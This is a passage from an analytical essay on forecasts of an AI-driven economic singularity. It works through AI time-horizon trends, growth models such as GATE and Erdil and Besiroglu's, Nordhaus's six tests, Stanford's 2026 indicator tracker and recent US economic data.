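The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses time horizons to estimate when AI will automate AI research. It has called METR's measure of them "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In *AI 2027*, the scenario the group published in 2025, AI could by 2027 do software tasks that take people years, if each doubling of the time horizon keeps taking less time than the last.

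The effect of this assumption depends on the endpoint. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours. In the middle column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a rate chosen only for illustration.

| Time horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Each doubling 10% shorter | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | September 2027 | August 2027 | June 2028 |
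| One working year | October 2028 | April 2028 | July 2030 |
| 100 working years | September 2030 | February 2029 | May 2034 |

The AI Futures Project has guessed that AI needs a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to start seriously improving itself. Shorter doublings hardly change the date for an endpoint that close, but they bring a horizon of 100 years forward by about a year and a half. The middle column also has a finite-time singularity, as in any hyperbolic model, because its doublings add up to only 36 months. Its horizon becomes infinite in November 2029, and its feedback exponent k is about 0.15.

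An infinite horizon is less absurd than an infinite population, because it would mean only that AI could complete a project of any length. Cotra gives a reason to expect something like it. People divide long projects into shorter pieces, so an AI that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might manage a project lasting years. She doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project well might itself take two months.

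Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025, and now double more than three times a year. This looks more like a single jump than steady acceleration. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability sped up around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, and warned that the change may be limited to programming and mathematics. As with Hanson's growth eras and Roodman's hyperbola, a jump and a continuous acceleration can look alike in past data but imply different dates.

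The doubling time could also increase. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) argues that the growth of time horizons is proportional to the growth of computation, because developers also need computation to discover better algorithms. If this is right, halving the growth rate of computation would double the doubling time to about seven months. The model assumes that software alone can't cause an acceleration, so it can't test whether one will happen that way.

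The AI Futures Project was right that the trend would speed up, but it overestimated by how much. The horizon would now have to double about every two months to reach even one working year by the end of 2027. By Naam's figures, the horizons in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times longer than those OpenAI and Google observe in their own work.

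## Growth models in which AI replaces labour

Time horizons and effective compute track how capable AI is, but a forecast of an economic singularity also needs an estimate of what AI would do to growth. Economists study this with models of how capital, labour and ideas combine to produce output. Most of these models give only the conditions under which growth would speed up. Economists also run a few of them forward from a starting point to produce a date.

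### Why growth is steady when people do the work

A standard model of production is

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, A is the level of technology, and α, usually about 0.35, sets how strongly output depends on capital. An economy can turn part of its output into more capital but not into more labour, because people in richer countries don't have more children.

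Capital alone can't keep an economy growing. Doubling it with the same number of workers raises output by 27% (a factor of 2^0.35) but doubles the cost of upkeep. Eventually all investment goes on repairs and replacements, so lasting growth in output per person has to come from better technology.

Research has diminishing returns too. Let r be the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use r = 0.32 in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, taking the value from a study of the American economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology then improves by 1.3% a year. Once capital has grown to match, output per person rises by about 2% a year.

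The richest economies have grown at roughly that rate since 1900, while their number of researchers has grown exponentially. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, accepts this explanation and concludes that incomes may stagnate as population growth slows, because the number of researchers will also grow more slowly.

AI could change this by turning labour into something an economy can build. Suppose an economy doubles its capital and its research effort. With a fixed number of workers, output rises by a factor of 2^(0.35 + 0.32), or 1.59. That is too little to pay for another doubling at the same pace, so growth fades. If AI does all the work, labour becomes another form of capital and α rises to 1. Output then rises by a factor of 2^(1 + 0.32), or 2.5, and each round of investment pays for a larger one. The condition for hyperbolic growth is

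α + r > 1

If r is 0.32, α has to exceed 0.68. The feedback loop is the same as in Kremer's model, where more people produce more ideas and more ideas support more people, except that the added population consists of AI systems instead of children.

### The elasticity of substitution

The condition above assumes that machines and people can replace each other to a particular degree. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures that degree. With equal weights for machine work M and human work L, the formula that Davidson used for bottlenecks in his 2023 model is

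Y = (½·M^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With one unit of each input, output is 1. Now let machine work grow a thousandfold while human work stays the same:

at σ = 0.5: ρ = −1, so Y = 1 / (0.0005 + 0.5) = 2.0

at σ = 2: ρ = 0.5, so Y = (½ × 31.6 + ½)² = 266

| Elasticity | Output with 1,000 times the machine work | Output with a million times the machine work | Labour's share of income with 1,000 times the machine work |
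|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 266 | 250,500 | 3% |

The last column assumes that each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. At an elasticity of 0.5, people are so scarce compared with machines that output stops rising and nearly all income goes to wages. At 2, output grows without limit and the share of income going to wages shrinks towards zero. An elasticity of 1 gives the standard production formula from the previous section.

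Studies of the American economy that Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, also assume a value below 1. One of their reasons is that, with a value above 1, accumulating capital would cause explosive growth even without further automation, which hasn't happened despite two centuries of accumulation.

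If the elasticity is below 1, making more machines of the present kind won't cause an explosion. AI matters in these models because it lets machines do tasks that only people could do before.

### Replacing workers and replacing researchers

Aghion and colleagues work out what happens when machines can do every task in the production of goods. Output becomes A·K, and its growth rate is

g + s·A − δ

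where g is the growth rate of technology, s is the share of output that people invest, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Since A keeps rising, so does the growth rate, but it stays finite at every date.

The acceleration can be slow. In one example, a fully automated economy invests 25% of its output, loses 5% of its capital a year and improves its technology by 2% a year, with A starting at 0.25. Its output grows by 3.25% a year at first, 9.5% after 35 years and 22% after 70. Growth reaches 20%, the threshold Nordhaus uses, after about 65 years.

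Replacing researchers can have a stronger effect. If machines do all the research, new ideas arrive at the rate

dA/dt = K·A^φ

where φ says how much existing ideas help or hinder the discovery of new ones. When φ is above zero, output becomes infinite in a finite time, even if people still make all the goods. In a simplified version with one variable, φ is the feedback exponent k, and the waiting time is again 1/(k·g).

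Bloom's estimate of r, 0.32, makes this less likely, because a φ above zero corresponds to an r above 1. If the estimate is right, machines that replaced every researcher but no other workers would raise output without starting a lasting acceleration.

Aghion and colleagues also show that an explosion doesn't always require complete automation. When the elasticity is exactly 1, α can stand for the share of production tasks that machines do. Writing b for the share of research tasks they do, the condition becomes

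α + b·r > 1

In the example, output becomes infinite even though machines do only half of each kind of task. This result assumes that φ is one half, which makes r equal to 2. If r is 0.32, machines must do about 76% of both kinds of task for output to become infinite. If the elasticity is below 1, they must do 100%.

These equations give a calendar year only when combined with a forecast of when machines will be able to do the tasks.

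### Growth from cheap digital workers

Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year. At 30%, the world economy would double every 2.6 years. Erdil and Besiroglu use nearly the same definition. This threshold is much lower than infinite output, and an economy could reach it without any feedback from research.

The argument for this starts from the cost of a digital worker. If society invests a share s of its output in machines and digital workers, and each digital worker costs c dollars to build, the economy settles at a constant growth rate proportional to s/c^0.7. Growth reaches 30% when s is 20% and c is $15,000. The $15,000 figure is based on the assumption that an AI system needs as much computation as a brain, about 10^15 FLOP a second, at the chip prices of the time.

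That cost of $15,000 looks too low. In their figures, a chip that costs $60,000, including three years of electricity, performs 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP a second. A digital worker would therefore cost about $37,500, and $15,000 is closer to the cost of one year of its work. The higher figure lowers growth to about 16%. Erdil and Besiroglu expect prices to halve every 2.5 years, so cheaper chips would make up the difference in a little over three years.

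The estimate of how much computation the brain performs matters more. If a digital worker needs 10^16 FLOP a second, which is in the upper part of their range, it costs ten times as much and growth falls to a fifth of its previous rate. They agree that explosive growth would then be unlikely until hardware became cheaper. Their calculation also leaves out the cost of robots, and an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000.

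A larger workforce can make more of the same goods, but this makes people richer only if the existing population wants and uses them. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that most people could consume far more without any new technology, since raising everyone to the living standard of their country's richest residents would multiply output many times.

### Tasks that machines can't do

The main economic argument against an explosion is that output depends on the tasks that improve least. It goes back to the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Farming became so productive that it now accounts for a small share of spending, while services, which improve slowly, account for a larger one. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, yet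 economic growth has not sped up.

In their simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so the share they can do approaches 100% without reaching it. The economy grows by a steady 2% a year. Labour still earns about two thirds of all income in the long run, because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive.

Erdil and Besiroglu use a similar model to reach a very different conclusion. Suppose that people can do only a share f of the tasks, all workers move to those tasks, and machine work on the others is unlimited. Compared with an economy without machines, output rises by a factor of

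(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks left to people | Elasticity 0.33 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 times | 4 times | 11 times |
| 25% | 8 times | 16 times | 130 times |
| 10% | 32 times | 100 times | 3,200 times |
| 5% | 89 times | 400 times | 36,000 times |

Even if bottlenecks eventually limit output, it can rise enormously first. Whether that rise counts as explosive depends on how long it takes. A hundredfold increase means growth of about 30% a year if it takes 17 years, but less than 10% a year if it takes 50.

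The two results are compatible. In the formula, at an elasticity of 0.5, output grows about twice as fast as the share of tasks done by humans shrinks. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, the economy grows by about 2%. For 30% growth, they would have to take over about 12% each year, and investors would have to build the machines quickly enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about the speed of automation, which neither model explains.

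The numbers in the table are upper limits, since machine work is never unlimited. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million digital workers, equal to about 3% of the human workforce. The elasticities come from economists' measurements of substitution between capital and labour as a whole, and how easily one task can make up for a shortage of another could be quite different.

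Full automation removes the human bottleneck, because no task then depends on a fixed number of people. This is a good reply to the usual form of Baumol's argument, but not to the version from Aghion and colleagues. They argue that even if machines did everything, some tasks might remain hard to improve because of natural laws, such as the thermodynamic limit on the efficiency of power plants. They apply the same reasoning to an intelligence explosion. An AI that became vastly better at thinking would change output only modestly if production still needed physical work that it couldn't speed up.

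Such limits must eventually end very fast growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that people could expand built-up land about a hundredfold and energy use even more. An economy growing 30% a year, with no gains in efficiency, would use up a hundredfold margin in less than 18 years. That is long enough for an explosion by their definition, but the limits rule out the infinite output in the equations.

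### How likely explosive growth is

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and judge how likely each is to prevent explosive growth once AI can do most or all human work.

| Objection | Their main answer | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains are huge, and cheaper training makes limits hard to enforce | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Current use is far below the limits | Unlikely |
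| Automation takes many decades | The last tasks add most to output, so growth is fastest at the end | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | It would have to leave a large share of tasks to people | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Their past errors have not leaned consistently one way | Unlikely |
| Research becomes much harder | Cheap digital workers can raise output without it | Very unlikely |
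| People prefer goods and services from other people | This probably covers only 5% to 10% of tasks | Very unlikely |
| Electricity and computers did not speed up growth | Neither could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| Physics limits production | The limits are too distant to matter this century | Very unlikely |

The reply about slow automation depends on forecasts of computing power. In it, the largest plausible gap between AI that noticeably affects the economy and AI that can do everything is ten orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is estimated to take at most 30 to 40 years to cross. At the rate effective compute has grown since 2020, it would take about ten years, though spending can't keep rising as fast as it has. If output instead rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only 12% a year.

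Their answer on regulation rests partly on Britain's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Parliament had repealed them by the 1840s. This shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading between countries. It is weaker evidence on whether governments could slow a technology's use at home, for instance by requiring a human doctor or judge.

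If five obstacles each had an independent 15% chance of preventing explosive growth, there would be a 56% chance that at least one of them did. Erdil and Besiroglu think the obstacles tend to occur together, which makes it less likely that any of them will prevent it. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonable. In their introduction, they make the bolder claim that there are even odds of both the automation and the growth happening.

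They report that Davidson's 2021 estimate was 30%, also assuming that sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Davidson had set out to check whether economics gave a reason to reject Cotra's forecast of about an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100, and he found no strong one. But he describes her transformative AI as AI that raises world growth to 20% or 30% a year, and by that standard his own estimate is far more cautious.

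Economists have been even more sceptical. In a survey that Davidson discusses, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Their mean forecast was 2.1%. The organisers had shown them growth rates only for the twentieth century and hadn't asked about advanced AI, so the answers are better evidence of what economists expect by default than of what they would expect from full automation.

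### A waiting time of 12 years

Some models do include the timing. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) describes machines replacing the researchers who improve AI. The growth rate of AI is proportional to the intelligence of whoever does the engineering. While people do it, that intelligence is fixed and AI improves exponentially. Once AI matches people, it takes over the engineering and its growth becomes hyperbolic with k = 1.

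Kendiukhov uses processor speed to represent AI's intelligence, with a doubling every 18 months, and assumes that people start 100 times ahead:

time to catch up: ln(100) / 0.462 = 10 years

time from then to the singularity: 1 / (1 × 0.462) = 2.2 years

That gives about 12 years, or 2032 if the count starts at publication. A tenfold error in the starting gap moves the date by five years. Kendiukhov offers the result as an illustration, since the estimates he cites of the brain's computing power run from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP a second, a range that moves the date by 57 years. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP a second, the figure Cotra's lifetime anchor uses, the supercomputer Kendiukhov takes as his starting point was already far ahead of it, and the singularity would have come in about 2012.

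The singularity disappears altogether if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, as in the case Sandberg described.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, joins a forecast of computing power to a model of the whole economy. Epoch AI's technical paper, *GATE* (2025), divides it into three parts:

1. Spending on chips, chip research and software research adds to the world's effective compute.
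2. Larger training runs let AI do more tasks. Between a starting threshold and full automation, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same share of tasks. The computation left over from training runs digital workers.
3. Digital workers, people and capital produce output, and part of it goes back into AI.

The third part uses the standard production formula with α at 0.35, but replaces labour with a combination of many tasks. The default elasticity between tasks is about 0.6, so tasks in short supply become bottlenecks. An imaginary planner who knows the future chooses how much to invest to maximise the value of people's consumption over time.

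In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that the default settings give world growth of 23% in 2027. That would exceed Nordhaus's 20% threshold for an economic singularity, putting the singularity in 2027 at the latest. Nordhaus's own model gives a date around 2100 or later. Potlogea and Ho consider the 2027 figure extremely unlikely. The world economy is growing by about 3% a year, so growth would have to rise more than sevenfold within a year.

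Annual growth in the model passes 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when AI can do 50% to 70% of them. This surprised Potlogea and Ho, who had expected stronger bottlenecks. A rough calculation with the default inputs explains the result by showing that if people keep 70% of the tasks and machine work on the rest is unlimited, output can rise by about 80% before anyone adds other capital. That is modest compared with the effect of full automation, but an 80% rise within three years means growth of more than 20% a year. Growth is high early on because the model automates tasks quickly.

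Epoch AI added three optional assumptions to make the results less extreme: developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors see a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and workers can't move to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. With all three, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation. In the rough calculation, preventing workers from changing tasks cuts the possible rise in output from 80% to 43%.

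The model conflicts with events most clearly in how much its planner invests. The default run calls for $25 trillion of spending on AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output. Stargate, the OpenAI data-centre project that Potlogea and Ho use for comparison, was a commitment of $500 billion. Adding the changes for research benefits and uncertain investors lowers the planner's spending only to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they concede that the model may omit something investors can see. The second explanation seems at least as good, because the planner knows that full automation is possible and real investors don't. Under either explanation, the simulated economy had diverged from the real one in its first year, so its 2027 date is of little use as a forecast.

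In announcing its *GATE* model (2025), Epoch AI warns against reading the results as precise predictions. It expects growth of roughly 2 to 20 times the usual 3% during automation, and enough computing power to automate most tasks within two decades even under cautious assumptions. But the standard model assumes that enough computation will eventually automate any task, so the cautious assumptions don't cover the possibility that it won't.

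GATE also leaves out things that would slow growth, such as the need for robots and training data. It leaves out a source of faster growth too, because it holds general technology constant and lets research improve only chips and AI software. According to the technical paper, letting research improve all technology would often produce hyperbolic growth, and a planner can't sensibly compare plans that lead to unlimited consumption. GATE therefore models AI that replaces workers, but omits most of the feedback from research that gives other models a finite-time singularity.

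In comments published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub, an outside reviewer, praised the model's treatment of computing power but questioned its fixed elasticity between tasks. He argued that AI that now helps experienced staff may later replace or supervise them, so how much people and machines complement each other should change during the simulation. He also thought that leaving out new tasks could alter the results, since AI may create jobs for people, such as taking part in trials of the drugs it develops.

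The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, also writing for Epoch AI, thought the model far too cautious. He said its assumptions effectively leave out AI that works faster or better than any person, and that even its 95th-percentile scenario was slower than his own middle case. Both reviewers could be right, because the model might predict the automation of human work too early and then underestimate what AI could do afterwards.

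## Economic tests for an approaching singularity

GATE and the other growth models project economic outcomes from assumptions about AI. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won a Nobel prize in 2018 for his work on climate change, instead asked which changes in national statistics would come before an economic singularity, then looked for them in American data. In the 2015, 2017 and 2021 versions of his paper, he concluded that the singularity is not near.

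### How growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model

The model has two inputs. One is information capital, K, such as computers and software. The other, L, is labour, which in the model also stands for everything else that production needs. Each unit of information capital becomes more productive at a steady rate h. If information capital earns a share α of all income, output grows at the rate

g = α·(h + growth of K) + (1 − α)·(growth of L)

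If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, α rises towards 1, labour stops limiting output, and the growth rate becomes

g = h + s·(Y/K) − δ

where Y is output, s is the share of it that people invest and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. In this final stage Y/K also grows at the rate h. With h at 10%, the middle term doubles about every seven years.

In Nordhaus's model, output grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date, as in Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. Because the equation has no singular year, Nordhaus dates the singularity by when growth reaches 20% a year.

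Nordhaus ran a simulation with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and h at 10%. Growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years, and it passes 20% at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. Workers' share of income shrinks toward zero, but they still get very rich because their wages are tripling every year by year 80.

### The six tests

The table shows the six tests in the 2017 version, which are the same as those in the published article. The data end between 2012 and 2015.

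| Test | Sign of an approaching singularity | American data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Two studies from 2014 put it at 0.7 and 1.25 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Accelerates | Peaked in the 1950s, and was 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Up by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, with a date of about 2100 |
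| Capital stock relative to output | Rises ever faster | Fell slowly from 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Rising slowly | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Productivity gains that statistics miss | Show up in industries that use information technology | No general acceleration | Negative |

Nordhaus regards the elasticity as critical, but it is the hardest of the six to measure. For 1948 to 2014, he estimates it at 1.08 if technology has favoured capital and labour equally, and 0.66 if it has steadily favoured one of them. These estimates fall on opposite sides of 1, and the data can't easily show which assumption is right.

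The sixth test concerns an objection from Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who argued that official figures miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002, so if their computers were improving faster than the statistics recorded, the unrecorded improvement would appear as unexplained productivity growth in industries such as airlines. From 1987 to 2014, productivity grew by 8% a year in computers and electronics, but Nordhaus found no broad acceleration elsewhere.

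The statistics could still miss gains to consumers. Consumers' purchases of information technology make up about 2.5% of output. Nordhaus supposes that the statistics understate growth in these products by 10% a year, and calculates that this would hide 0.025 percentage points of total growth. The correct figure is 0.25 points (2.5% of 10%). That is a quarter of measured productivity growth at the time, so it is less trivial than he suggests, but it is far below a threshold of 20%.

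The 2015 version used two other tests in place of the first and last. If a singularity were approaching, the prices of capital goods should have been falling faster and faster relative to wages, but Nordhaus found that the decline slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% after 2000. Wage growth should have been speeding up, but it slowed from 2.0% a year to 1.1%. Both tests failed, so replacing them didn't produce the conclusion.

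### Where the date of 2100 comes from

The date comes from a straight line. Capital's share of American income was about 40% in 2015, so at 0.47 points a year it would take

(80 − 40) / 0.47 = 85 years

to reach the 80% at which growth took off in the simulation. Nordhaus gives a margin of 20 years either way, depending on the years used to estimate the trend. But he also reports that the share has risen by only about 0.2 points a year since 1990, and at that rate the wait is 200 years.

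He assumed constant percentage growth for information capital instead of linear growth. His figures for information-processing equipment and intellectual property, which includes software and research, add up to 4.6% of all capital in 1960 and 10.1% in 2012. The next table applies both growth laws to both series.

| Series and trend | Year it reaches 80%, straight line | Year it reaches 80%, constant percentage growth |
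|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income, since 2000 | 2100 | 2074 |
| Capital's share of income, since 1990 | 2215 | 2154 |
| Information capital's share of all capital, 1960 to 2012 | About 2670 | About 2150 |

All these dates come from one economist's data and a single endpoint. Nordhaus calls such projections "clearly a primitive exercise", and the spread of dates supports his assessment.

The endpoint also has problems. Capital in the simulation means information capital, but the 40% share in the data also includes income from houses, factories and ordinary machines. In the model, a steady 40% share with h at 10% would imply growth of nearly 7% a year, two or three times the American rate. Information capital's share of income is much smaller than 40%, which would put the date later.

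Other models reach very fast growth at a lower capital share, which would bring the fast growth sooner. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Economic growth then reaches 15% a year, while labour still receives 45% of income, down from 60%. For this to happen, capital's share would have to rise by almost four percentage points a year, about eight times as fast as in Nordhaus's trend.

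### Stanford's monthly tracker

In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, directed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, turned Nordhaus's question into a set of 12 indicators that it updates every month. According to its page *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), the lab kept Nordhaus's tests for productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital.

The paper dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely and consistent estimates are hard to get. It dropped unmeasured productivity for a similar reason, but includes plans to add an indicator based on surveys of what people think free or cheap digital goods are worth.

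The lab also dropped the ratio of capital to output, because it could move either way. Companies may build a lot of computing capacity before it raises output much, which would push the ratio up. But once machines can do most work, each unit of capital should produce more, which would push it down. Nordhaus's equations support this objection, because output grows in proportion to effective capital near the end of his simulation. Even the quality-adjusted ratio therefore stops rising just as growth explodes.

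Economic tests for an approaching singularity include output growth, output per hour of work, energy use and real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). Interest rates are the most forward-looking, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders should demand higher rates before the growth arrives.

Two other additions trace spending on a product through all its suppliers and measure the share that goes to the owners of capital. A share of 100% would mean that machines make the product, its parts and the machines themselves without paid labour.

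To rate an indicator, the lab works through these steps:

1. Fit a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The model also includes the tendency of a high or low value to persist for a while. Shares are first converted to a scale with no upper or lower limit.
2. Take the trend's value in 2010 and hold it flat from then on.
3. Simulate many possible histories after 2019 around that flat level, allowing for error in the fitted trend.
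4. Compare the indicator's latest one-year average with the simulated ones.

An average at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and the 95th as mild evidence. Anything at or below the 20th counts as contradictory evidence, and the rest is neutral. The results of 1 July 2026 were:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong (2) | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
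| Mild (4) | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral (6) | Growth in output; total factor productivity growth; growth in output per hour; capital's share along the supply chain for electronics; the highest such share in any industry; growth in energy use |
| Contradictory (0) | None |

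The lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. In the version published at the launch, real interest rates were still neutral, so the tally was two strong indicators, three mild and seven neutral. A later edition of the lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) also reports no decisive evidence.

Six of the 12 indicators are above the 80th percentile, compared with the two or three expected by chance if the indicators were independent. But they aren't independent. Three of the six measure the spread of software and computing equipment, and may largely reflect a single change.

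Because the baseline is flat, a series that keeps rising as it did before 2019 gets further from its 2010 level each year, and can earn a strong rating without accelerating. The lab chose this baseline because it wanted a persistent trend to count as evidence. It notes that both indicators rated strong are continuing their historical upward trends. Nordhaus got his date of 2100 by assuming that the capital share would keep to its old trend, so a strong rating doesn't suggest that the singularity is any closer than he thought.

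The neutral ratings are more informative. If machines were starting to replace labour throughout the economy, productivity should be speeding up as capital's share rises. Productivity isn't speeding up, and in electronics, the industry that makes the machines, capital's share along the supply chain is flat or falling slightly.

### The American economy in 2026

More recent figures show the same mixture. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Output per hour rose 2.1% from a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the previous two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026). Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of national income, and 2026 may be the first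 year since records began in 1929 in which their share is below half (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026).

Growth of 4.3% is fast for the United States, but it covers a single quarter, and ordinary events have produced fast growth before without leading to a lasting acceleration. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* lists 2004 and 2021 as years when growth exceeded 3.5%. The housing bubble was beginning in 2004, and in 2021 the economy was recovering from the pandemic recession.

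In 2026 part of the growth comes from building AI infrastructure. A new data centre adds to output while companies build and equip it, even if the AI inside it never replaces a worker. The same spending raises information equipment's share of capital, and probably electricity generation as well, so an investment boom could explain several of the tracker's mild ratings.

Such a rise has reversed before. According to the lab's June 2026 research note, information equipment's share of business equipment fell from 2000 to 2015 and has only now returned to its early-2000s level. The economist John Quiggin points out in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026) that for decades demand for computing has grown about as fast as its price has fallen, which has kept the industry's share of the economy roughly constant. He expects that if AI transforms a few fields, such as coding, and leaves most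 others unchanged, investors will lose most of the money they have put into data centres and the boom will stop.

Productivity is also hard to interpret. An Economist article republished in The Nightly, *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, notes that tighter immigration rules have removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low. This raises average national productivity without making anyone more productive. A sharp fall in temporary jobs has had a similar effect.

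Labour's share began falling long before today's AI, which weakens what looks like the best evidence for a singularity. Nordhaus noted that some economists attribute much of the earlier rise in capital's share to housing or to measurement errors. High profits during an investment boom could also lower labour's share for a few years. The 49.6% figure for labour isn't directly comparable with Nordhaus's 40% for capital, because the remainder of national income includes some taxes and the earnings of the self-employed.

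### How late the evidence would come

These series measure AI's effect on the economy, which may lag well behind what AI can do, so a lack of change in them is weak evidence about AI's abilities. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The time horizons of the best AI models have risen steeply since March 2025, while productivity growth has not departed from its past trend. According to an estimate in the Economist article, only 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year before.

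Normal economic statistics in 2026 are fairly weak evidence about the date of a singularity. Suppose one forecaster expects an economic singularity in 2030 and another expects it in 2100. If the first gave an 80% chance that the statistics would still look normal in 2026, and the second was certain they would, normal statistics reduce the odds of 2030 relative to 2100 by only a fifth. If growth were still 3% in late 2029, that would be very strong evidence against the first forecast.

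In the 2021 version, Nordhaus says that his tests can give early warning of a singularity, but how early depends on the speed of the change. In his simulation, information capital improves at a steady 10% a year, so the signs build up over decades. In Davidson's model, the whole takeoff lasts about three years. An indicator that averages a full year of data, and that government statisticians may later revise, would give little warning of such a fast takeoff.

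In a forum discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant accepted the tests as evidence against an early singularity and said that economic arguments alone would probably put the chance of one by 2100 below 50%. But the participant didn't trust Nordhaus's method more than Roodman's, because it relies on a small amount of recent data and on strong assumptions about how technology would change. The participant also doubted Roodman's model because it ignores the tendency of slow periods to last, and estimated that allowing for this would delay Roodman's date by at least 20 to 40 years.

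Narrower data may show an effect sooner than national totals. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also tracks employment at 25,000 American firms that use the payroll company ADP. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, jobs for workers aged 22 to 25 have shrunk by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI, and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. For workers of all ages, jobs have grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed.

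The youngest group made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample, so a large change in that group hardly affects the total. The cause is also in dispute. A Danish study cited by the lab found the same age pattern, but the pattern was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Another study attributed the fall in junior hiring to remote work.

Defenders of the economic tests can reply that economic transformation is the event being forecast. Transformative AI and Nordhaus's singularity are both defined by changes in the economy. If AI passes every test researchers set for it and output still grows by 3% a year, neither has arrived. The Stanford lab chose direct economic measures for this reason.

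That reply is right about how to judge a forecast once its date has come. For instance, output will determine whether Epoch AI's simulated growth of 23% in 2027 was right, whatever AI can do by then. But this doesn't make the tests good at predicting. They can show that a transformation hasn't happened yet, but the date of 2100 also requires assuming that slow trends will stay slow, which believers in an early singularity deny.

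The reply also assumes that official statistics would record a transformation, but in Khanna's *Now you see it, now you don't* (2026), the economist Michael Spence suggests that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the data. So far, though, the unrecorded gains seem modest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the value that American consumers get from generative AI, beyond what they pay for it, at $172 billion a year, or roughly half of one per cent of the country's output. Even if all of that value had appeared in a single year and the statistics had missed it entirely, growth that year would have been only about half a percentage point higher than reported.

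## Which assumptions account for the century of disagreement

The main forecasts run from November 2026 to 2126. Changing one assumption at a time shows which assumptions cause the spread. Sandberg considers this the best use of such models, because they force people to state their assumptions. He thinks the predictions may matter less than how they change when an assumption changes.

### Which forecasts conflict

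The latest date on the list, 2126, is when digital storage could match the DNA of all living things. That could happen whatever AI or the economy has done by then, so the date is compatible with nearly all the others. Without it, the latest forecast is for around 2100.

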